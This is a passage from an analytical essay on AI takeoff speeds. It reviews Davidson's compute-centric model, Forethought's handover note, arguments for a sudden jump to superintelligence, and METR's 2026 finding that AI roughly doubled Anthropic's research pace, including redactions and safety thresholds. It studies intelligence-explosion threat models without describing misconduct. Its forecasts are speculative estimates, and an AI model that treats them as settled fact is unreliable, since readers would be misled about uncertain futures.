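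So AI could take over a fifth of research tasks while spending still explained most of the acceleration. In the model, the feedback loop would be weak at that stage and become strong shortly afterward.

### A hundred million AI researchers

Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained human-level AI has enough chips to run a huge number of copies. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with deliberately cautious numbers, including a training run of 10^32 operations instead of Davidson's usual 10^36.

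Suppose the training run takes four months, or about 10.5 million seconds. The chips then perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a second. If the company uses a tenth of the chips to run AI researchers, and each researcher needs 10^16 operations a second to match a person, it can run about 95 million of them. Davidson rounds this to 100 million.

Next, he estimates how much work they have to do. He assumes that about 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He also assumes that ideas will be 100 times harder to find by the time human-level AI arrives, which raises the requirement to 4 million researcher-years.

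Davidson's estimate of about a month for the first doubling is about twice what his own inputs imply, since 4 million researcher-years divided among 100 million researchers is 0.04 years, or about two weeks. He warns readers not to trust the exact numbers, and two assumptions matter more than this error.

The hundredfold increase in difficulty comes from research effort growing by 23% a year for 20 years. This fits a forecast of human-level AI in the 2040s. If such AI arrives much earlier, researchers will have used up fewer of the easy ideas, and the doubling could require far less work.

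The example also assumes that 100 million researchers work 100 million times as fast as one. In practice they would duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. If it instead takes four times as many researchers to double the pace, an AI workforce about 4,750 times larger than today's 20,000 researchers works only about 69 times as fast, the square root of 4,750. The hundredfold increase in difficulty also shrinks to tenfold, because past researchers were less efficient when working in parallel too. The first doubling then takes 2 × 10/69 years, or about three and a half months.

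The calculation also doesn't include time for experiments. On the other hand, it leaves out some advantages of AI researchers, which could run faster than people, work without sleep and all be copies of the best one. Davidson guesses that these advantages make each AI researcher about 60 times as productive as a person, though this would help much less if the researchers were all waiting for chips.

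### Results

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The median time from 20% to 100% of tasks was 2.9 years. It was below 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and above 12.5 years in another tenth.

The median is shorter than the five years from his best-guess inputs for two reasons. The typical gap in the simulations was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four, because he threw out combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than a small part of the economy or of research. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be doing much of the research when takeoff began.

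The simulations also show how the pace changes before AI can automate everything. The table gives each quantity's median doubling time in years.

| Time before full automation | Software quality | Computation per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Software progress barely accelerates between ten and five years before full automation, but its doubling time falls from 14 months to about ten weeks between two years and one year before it. The figures for world output are too optimistic, because the model assumes that companies deploy AI as soon as it is ready. They also show why Davidson's takeoff is hard to classify by Christiano's definition. He expects a couple of doublings of world output to take only a third or a quarter as long as the doubling before, and he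 counts a quarter or less as fast.

Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement. He raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities, which the model excludes. He also made takeoffs generally about 30% longer, because companies need time to deploy AI, gather data and move staff to new work. The median stayed at three years, but his final distribution gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years.

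He estimates that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that very significantly surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks, would take less than a year. He bases this mainly on software. Human-level AI would multiply the research effort on software by more than ten, and software was already doubling roughly once a year without it. He recognises that progress might be much harder by then, or depend on expensive experiments and training runs that last months, but he thinks a year would probably still be enough.

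### What the results depend on

The two most important inputs, the computation needed to train human-level AI and the gap, have the least evidence behind them. The next most important are how well researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research, followed by how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy. The bottleneck parameter ρ is sixth.

Davidson also ran the simulations with a much lower training requirement, a median of about 10^31 operations. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. A low requirement leaves less room for a large gap. It also means that companies reach the gap while their largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of it just by increasing that share.

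Alexander tried to remove the acceleration on the website and found it fairly difficult. Most changes moved the dates without altering the shape of the curve. One change that worked was to set the parameter for parallel research close to zero, so that adding researchers achieves almost nothing.

Another was to set "labor substitution" in research close to zero. Alexander thought this was ρ, but in the formula, raising ρ from −0.5 to nearly zero weakens the bottlenecks and should make the acceleration stronger, not weaker. His result would make sense if the setting were the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which approaches zero when work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds.

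The acceleration also disappeared when Alexander chose the website's "conservative" settings, even with both of these parameters back at their usual values. So Davidson's ranges include scenarios with no intelligence explosion, although reaching them this way requires many inputs to be unfavourable at once. Alexander had the impression that preventing an explosion by changing either parameter alone would require values that don't match what economists observe elsewhere. But he added that nobody has observed an economy with 100 million AI researchers.

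### Which inputs are out of date

Davidson's inputs for the speed of progress are out of date. He assumed that software quality doubled every 2.5 years and would double every 2.2 years after the wake-up. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.0x a year for 2020 to 2025, it doubles in under eight months.

Investment has also sped up earlier than Davidson expected. According to Alexander, the model put the wake-up around 2034, but the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which is already close to the pace Davidson expected after the wake-up.

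Together, these changes weaken one of the model's main lessons. Effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year, while Davidson expected 0.7 without AI's help, even at the height of the investment boom. At the recent rate, AI would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about four years with no further feedback. A short takeoff is therefore more plausible than it was in 2023, but it would be weaker evidence that AI was speeding up research. Feedback would matter most if spending slowed, as it must at some point, because no company can use more chips than the world has.

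The estimates of the training requirement and the gap have not become outdated in the same way, because nobody has been able to measure either. It is hard even to say what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can readily do today. The model also still leaves out data, which Davidson listed as a limitation. If the hardest tasks require new kinds of data or practice environments that take years to build, takeoff could be slow however fast effective compute grows.

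### How sudden the handover could be

Davidson's figure of five years with feedback reflects both how long AI takes to learn the remaining research tasks and how much it speeds up research along the way. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, treats these as separate questions. AI could take over research in months and make it only twice as fast, or take over across decades and make it 100 times as fast.

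Forethought measures the handover with elasticities, meaning how much a 1% increase in the number of AIs or people speeds up progress. The handover begins when the elasticity for AIs exceeds a tenth of the elasticity for people, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. Taken literally, it ends when AI and people matter about equally, well before AI does nearly everything. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the handover would run from about 9% of tasks automated to about 47%. Forethought acknowledges that both thresholds are arbitrary, but the endpoint matters to forecasters who compare handover times, because people may still be doing half the work when this handover ends.

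How sudden the handover is also depends on what AI is improving. Forethought distinguishes between AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more chips. The handover is likely to come first and most suddenly in software, because the tasks are entirely virtual and fairly similar, and companies already have plenty of data on them. Chip design is virtual too, but its tasks are more varied and there is much less data online. Building chips involves physical work, which takes longer and produces data more slowly.

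| Area of progress | Main delay before an improvement helps AI | Possible initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring a design into factories and make the chips | 2 to 4 times from a narrow AI designer |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Probably the smallest |

Forethought calls the software estimates very speculative. The figure for chip technology comes from interviews about a narrow AI designer that thinks 100 times as fast as a person. A "perfect" chip design might speed up hardware progress by 4 to 14 times if it came within two years.

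Faster software research alone would have a smaller effect on overall progress. Algorithms account for a little under half of the recent growth in effective compute, so if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow about one and a half times as fast. With a 20-fold software speed-up, it would grow nearly ten times as fast. Forethought's range therefore covers both a modest change that would be hard to distinguish from the effect of spending and an obvious acceleration.

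The range could widen further if the loops affect each other. A large, rapid improvement in software might produce AI that is suddenly good at designing chips, or that can shorten the delays in making them. The later handovers could then be abrupt even though their tasks are harder to automate.

Forethought's definition of software includes methods that improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation on each one, as OpenAI's o1 does. Davidson modelled this as a trade-off between training and running AI, and found that including it brought human-level AI forward by about five years. The trade-off could also make the handover more sudden, because a company with many spare chips could automate a task before it had trained a model large enough to do the task quickly.

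Davidson's 100 million researchers might find enough improvements in two weeks to double the quality of AI software, but the company could use only some of them straight away because training a new model takes three months. It could fine-tune its existing model or run it more efficiently within days, while improvements to the main training process would have to wait for the next model. If most of the gains came from improving that process, and training runs didn't get shorter, Davidson's year from human-level AI to superintelligence would leave time for only about four new models.

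## A single insight: the case for a sudden jump

Davidson's model leaves out sudden jumps, but in the single-insight scenario one discovery accounts for the whole takeoff. The scenario depends on three conditions:

- Today's methods lack an ingredient, and no affordable amount of compute makes up for it.
- Researchers find the ingredient in one step, or in parts that do almost nothing until the last one is in place.
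- The discovery works at once on existing chips, without years of further engineering.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. For example, if existing methods can reach human level without the ingredient, a brilliant idea might still get AI there sooner, but AI would already be close or on its way.

The ingredient might also come in pieces that are each useful on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole ingredient is worth four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that researchers find one of its eight equal parts every three months. If ordinary progress adds one order of magnitude a year, effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude a year for two years. This takeoff would be very fast, but no single discovery would add more than half an order of magnitude.

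Or the discovery might take a long time to scale up. In 2017, researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models (LLMs). Scott Alexander points out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that ChatGPT, the transformer's first commercial success, came five years later, and that companies spent most of those years scaling up.

### What today's methods might lack

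"Brute-force pattern matching" and "true intelligence" are too vague to test. *Future of AI*, a chapter in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the first a more exact meaning. A deep learning model is a very complicated curve, and training adjusts its parameters until the curve fits a large dataset. Developers then freeze the parameters. On this account, the finished model is a static database that can retrieve and blend what it stored in training but can't store anything new, so it struggles with novelty.

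This describes the model alone, but companies now combine their models with notes, search tools and programs. Asking what the whole system can do is more useful, and at least three of the abilities that critics find lacking can be measured.

Learning from few examples is the simplest to measure, by counting how many demonstrations a system needs before it can do an unfamiliar task reliably. If a new employee needs five to ten, a system that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000, which would rule it out for most jobs that its developers hadn't prepared it for.

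Continual learning means getting better at a job while doing it and keeping the improvement, so it should lower the error rate as the work goes on. Suppose an AI system gets 1% of steps wrong however long it has worked on a project, while a person starts at 5% but halves the rate every 20 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the person makes about two mistakes, nearly all in the first hundred steps, while the AI makes about ten.

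Reasoning outside the training distribution means solving problems unlike any in the training data. This is the hardest of the three to test, because outsiders rarely know what a company trained on. Examiners can write new problems after training ends, but they must still decide how different a problem has to be to count as new. They also need to test people on the same problems, since most people are bad at this too.

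All three abilities come in degrees. A system might need 300 demonstrations this year and 100 next year, with no single day on which pattern matching turned into intelligence. A jump requires one of these abilities to arrive suddenly or a modest improvement in one to have enormous effects.

Yann LeCun, who helped found deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, are probably the best-known critics of language models. In Alexander's summary, LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun wants systems that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to predict the results of their actions and to plan. Marcus has long argued for adding explicit symbols and rules.

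Neither view implies a sudden jump. LeCun's proposed design has several components, and engineers could improve them one at a time. The kind of hybrid Marcus favours could start with a few rules attached to a neural network and gain more over time. Someone can believe that LLMs are a dead end and still expect their replacement to remain mediocre for ten years.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The standard argument that one addition can have enormous effects comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky made it in 2008, in a passage reproduced in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

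1. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago and still share about 95% of their DNA.
2. Humans do science and build rockets, and chimpanzees do nothing comparable.
3. So few genetic changes in so short a time leave little room for many separate inventions. A small change to an ape's brain must have been enough.
4. General intelligence may therefore have a threshold, like a machine that works far better "once the last gear is added".
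5. AI could cross the same threshold, and a small change in design would then take it from unimpressive to human level or beyond.

Yudkowsky claimed only that evolutionary history "lightly suggests" a threshold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds that later gains in intelligence apparently didn't need exponentially more natural selection, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". In *New report*, his outline of the paper, he also attributes most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans to better brain "software" rather than brain size.

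The 2013 paper uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a threshold works, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While k is below 1, the radiation rises a little and levels off. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the radiation began to double every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because uranium releases about 0.6% of its neutrons after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Fermi could predict all this because he understood uranium better than anyone understands intelligence.

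Brain size weakens the third step of the argument. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so better software is not the only difference. In Davidson's comparison of brains with AI models, a tenfold increase in size corresponds to about 100 times the training compute, so a threefold increase would need about nine times as much. Effective compute has recently grown slightly more than ninefold each year. If size explained the whole difference, AI might take about a year to repeat the step from chimpanzee to human. That would be fast, but companies would have time to release several models during that year.

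Christiano has a different objection, which is that natural selection was not favouring science, technology or the passing on of knowledge in chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on them. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once such skills became an advantage, selection for them grew stronger and they improved quickly. Even then the pressure was weak, since someone who teaches the group gets only a small part of the benefit. *Changing selection pressures argument*, on Issa Rice's wiki, traces this objection to a 2018 blog post.

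AI companies constantly select for usefulness. If a simple change would make their systems much more useful, they have every reason to adopt it at once, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. On this view, chimpanzees are a poor guide to what AI will be like shortly before human level. Chimpanzees are useless at office work because evolution never selected them for it. A company would have trained an AI system at a comparable stage to reason from the beginning, so the system might already do a good part of what a person can do.

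### Could developers miss something simple?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The reply depends on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their systems. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, although he found it hard to define either claim precisely.

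He considers three possible reasons why other animals never developed advanced culture.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without human-level skills of other kinds | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly as the other skills improve |
| Natural selection didn't directly favour it | 45% | Christiano is right, and developers can avoid the delay |
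| It is too complex to evolve before the other skills | 15% | A new skill could appear quickly once AI has the skills it depends on |

Simple mathematics supports the first row. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts for 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, including the one that fails. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average length from 10 attempts to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. Slightly better copying lets knowledge survive far longer, so a species could suddenly start to accumulate culture without gaining a new kind of mental ability.

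*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on Ngo's essay, treats the first claim as nearly certain because humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. The disagreement is then about whether AI developers would overlook such changes.

Ngo thinks AI researchers could overlook such an insight. They neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on their limitations. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for apes. Researchers choose only the general design of a modern AI system and what to train it on. An automatic process sets the parameters, and researchers don't understand the result well. If they can't measure the ability they want, they will train on easier tasks and hope that the ability emerges, which leaves them in much the same position as natural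 selection.

Ngo's most important point for the single-insight scenario is that an insight may be worth more when there is more compute to use it on. It may instead save a fixed amount of compute, in which case steady growth in compute will smooth over the discovery. To illustrate the first case, suppose a new method only matches the old one at 10^22 operations, and its advantage grows by half an order of magnitude for every further order of magnitude of compute. A company that discovers the method when its largest training run is 10^24 operations gets a tenfold improvement, while one that discovers it at 10^28 gets a thousandfold improvement. Ngo tentatively thinks AI has moved towards this first case, where a later discovery produces a bigger jump.

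In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. He argues that each animal learned from scratch and nearly all of that knowledge disappeared when it died, while its species' genes changed only slightly. Once humans could build on what earlier generations had learned, progress was bound to speed up enormously. AI training has no such waste to eliminate, and language models start with a large share of humanity's written knowledge, so they already have much of the benefit that culture gave our ancestors.

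That makes it important to know how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from culture and how much from cleverer individuals, a question Yudkowsky himself raised. The more culture explains, the less we can infer about AI from the gap. The evidence is poor. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that human genes have had about ten thousand generations to adapt to culture. So children's ability to absorb knowledge, for example, may be a result of culture rather than what started it.

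### A brain in a box in a basement

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a new case for a sudden jump. In the scenario he defends, a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent while the rest of the world looks much as it does now. People used to call this a "brain in a box in a basement", and most AI safety researchers had stopped taking it seriously. The scenario requires all three of the conditions above.

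Byrnes's evidence that something is missing is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building it must fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body. Humans developed farming, science and spacecraft with the same brain design. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that no one has worked out what it is. He doubts that language models have it or ever will.

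He guesses that researchers could use the algorithm to train a human-level system with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be about 2 × 10^22, an amount available to tens of thousands of groups around the world.

Byrnes then argues that the final step to superintelligence will be short. Language models became impressive early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation helps much less beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the program that learned board games by playing against itself. For a long time it would struggle to do anything that language models couldn't, and few people would pay attention to it. But a system able to reach human understanding on its own could go beyond it with a little more work. He estimates that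 getting from a system that is clearly relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most and possibly a single training run.

This argument does not depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks the jump will already have happened by the time a system is good enough to do excellent AI research, and that self-improvement will only shorten the end of it. He also challenges those who expect progress to be gradual to name the bottleneck that would keep a brain-like system below superintelligence for years but still let it be useful.

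He puts the new approach 5 to 25 years away but doesn't claim to be certain. In *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, an exchange with readers, he says he isn't confident enough to discourage people from preparing for dangerous language models. He also says he disagrees less than it might seem with anyone who expects AI systems doing research to invent the new approach. In that case, gradual feedback would come first and a sudden jump would follow.

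### What the critics say

Companies have invested enormous sums in AI well before it has reached human level. A researcher who replied to Byrnes counts this as evidence against his view. People who expected gradual progress predicted heavy investment, because they thought AI would become valuable step by step. Someone who expects a small team to succeed suddenly has no reason to predict such investment, although it doesn't contradict their view.

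The critic thinks this evidence favours gradual progress by about two to one, which seems about right. At that ratio, someone who started at 50% for the sudden scenario should move to 33%, and someone who started at 90% should move to 82%. The investment counts against Byrnes because he could say that any amount of money was going into the wrong kind of AI.

The same critic sees about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or their equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. Byrnes's prediction is broader, since he allows up to two years. It is better compared with the critic's estimate for any sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress, which is 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% before AI is vastly superhuman.

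The usual reply to the missing bottleneck is that the first version of a technology is bad. The first systems with real continual learning would probably forget things, learn slowly and use far more compute than necessary, and engineers would fix these problems one after another. Another critic doubts that such modest hardware could be enough. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of the gaming graphics card that Byrnes thinks might be enough. But no one knows how many bytes are needed to represent a connection.

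Byrnes is right that the genome shows a compact recipe for general intelligence exists, but a short recipe can still take a long time to find, and neuroscientists have been looking for decades. The recipe could also be useful before it is complete. Mice have a cortex too, so an early version of the algorithm might give researchers something like a mouse, then something better. Byrnes's takeoff is so sudden because of his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which rests mainly on his ideas about an algorithm that nobody has seen.

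Cheap computing gives his argument some support. The critic who cited investment estimates that the computation of a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and may cost $30,000 by 2030. If brain-like algorithms exist, many more people will soon be able to afford to look for them.

### How long a new paradigm would take

Alexander's 2026 post responds to a common argument that human-level AI is far away because language models need replacing. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that LLMs will never reach human level, and asks how different their replacement would have to be. He expects it to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. The missing advance might then be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

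Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted t years will last about t more. In its standard mathematical form, the chance of waiting more than another s years is t/(t + s). He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and transformers to 2017.

| An advance as big as | Years since it happened | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
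| Transformers | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives the 25% and 50% figures, and the last column is calculated from the formula. Alexander emphasises the 25% column, where the wait is three to five years. People who believe in LLMs expect to wait about that long for human-level AI, so the need for a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss the risk. He thinks the true wait is probably shorter, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them.

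The argument succeeds against anyone who is sure that human-level AI is decades away, but it leaves a lot of room for doubt. By the same rule, there is a 75% chance that the advance takes longer than three to five years, and a 25% chance that it takes longer than 27 to 48. We can also use Lindy's Law to estimate when an advance of a given size will come, but not whether it will be enough for human-level AI.

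Alexander also expects the switch to be smooth. Companies have no reason to gamble on new methods while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stall, he predicts a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know. The one that works will then take over where LLMs stopped, "going at the same rate". So he thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even if LLMs can't sustain it.

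This is in tension with another of his points, that a new method won't need years of scaling up because companies already have the chips. Transformers rose gradually because they did need those years, and the public saw a series of larger and better models between 2017 and 2022. A company that found a new method in 2030 could use it in a full-sized training run almost immediately. If the method gained more from compute than LLMs do, as in the example with 10^28 operations, the first large model would be far above the old trend.

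The company would probably have some warning, because researchers normally try a method at small scale before they spend a billion dollars on it. In that example, trial runs at 10^23 and 10^24 operations would show the new method ahead by factors of about 3 and 10, and researchers who extrapolated from these results would expect a factor of 1,000 at full scale. Unless the company published the trials, everyone else would find out when it released the model.

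## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Gradual feedback should leave evidence well before AI reaches human level, in the form of progress that growing budgets and staff can't explain.

Most of that evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Outsiders can check only part of it, so we look first at the trends that anyone can follow.

### Public trends

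Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, about 90% faster than before. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the best score rose from 150 (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. So the rate of improvement increased once, in 2024, and has been nearly constant since.

METR's time horizon, the other widely used measure, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most benchmarks can't track long trends because AI soon masters each one, and scores on the harder replacement aren't comparable. METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks on a single scale, the time they take a person, which ranges from a second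 to a working day.

In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 3.6 hours at the slower pace and 17 hours at the faster one.

The measure is least reliable for the best models, because METR has few long tasks to test them on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to noise. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, the horizon was only 27 minutes. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring of 2026. The measure would therefore barely show a sharp acceleration since then.

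Mythos Preview also shows how hard it is to infer a trend from one model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, and finds that the gain in ECI implies progress at 1.86 to 4.28 times the usual pace. Converted into a time horizon, the gain would be an increase from about 12 hours to 87.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for results like this. Anthropic might have been lucky or catching up with its competitors. It might have trained a much larger model, which would bring future progress forward without changing the long-run rate. AI might have learned general skills that help with all long tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor,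 which suggested that the model was about five times larger. In May, Todd thought the first two explanations were the most likely.

The acceleration of 2024 is just as ambiguous. It came at about the same time as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a long time even if AI played no part in inventing it. Separating feedback from better methods and bigger budgets requires records of a company's staff, chips and experiments, which companies keep secret.

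### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff examined some of these records between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave them "unprecedented access" to its internal data. METR's list of this data, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of algorithms over time, staff numbers, computing power in many areas, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

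METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 in the system card, the technical document released with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

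| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's data with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The estimate of 1.4 fits the public ECI trend better, since that trend has hardly sped up since 2024. If every leading company had doubled its pace, the best public score should be rising much faster than 16 points a year, unless the extra progress is mostly in unreleased models. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors or had a slow start.

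METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the past year's acceleration. For example, if a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also notes that AECI consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress on vaguer work may be slower. On the other hand, some growth rates rose again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

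METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This counts against one of Todd's favoured explanations, at least as an explanation of the whole year's acceleration. METR had expected little acceleration, reasoning that, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce it.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The published case for AI's role rests on ruling out training compute as the cause, and on interviews and surveys that METR considers consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little work entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

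The 80% is also based on evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

The number is AI's share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's research. If we split the 1.9 multiplicatively, AI contributes a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and other causes contribute about 1.14. The baseline is also a period when Anthropic's programmers already used AI. If AI had made research 10% faster in that period, AI's full speed-up of research in October 2026 would be 1.1 × 1.67, or about 1.84.

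### Secret models and a share sale

Three of the models in METR's data are known publicly only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Outsiders can't test these models or judge whether Anthropic tuned them to do well on the tasks in its index.

The Haiku 5.5 estimate was already 1.7 without the unreleased models, so the acceleration doesn't come from them alone. Mowshowitz observes that the public models by themselves could still be read as showing a single step up at Mythos, with the old rate before and after it. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible because they continue the faster trend, and a lasting increase in the rate is better evidence of feedback than a one-time jump.

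The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could say only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the claim about causes, which is the most important one, with the weakest public evidence.

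Anthropic also had a lot at stake financially. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose products help to improve themselves. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

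Anthropic's earlier statements don't look exaggerated, however. In April 2026, it described the speed-up as "well short of" a doubling in its system card for Mythos Preview. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged a large speed-up but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

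Anthropic had a reason to stay below 2, because its safety policy uses a doubling of its pace as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, says the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy.

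So Anthropic has conflicting interests. A fast-improving AI company is attractive to investors, but one that has passed its own safety threshold may have to take expensive precautions. METR had also criticised the company before. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

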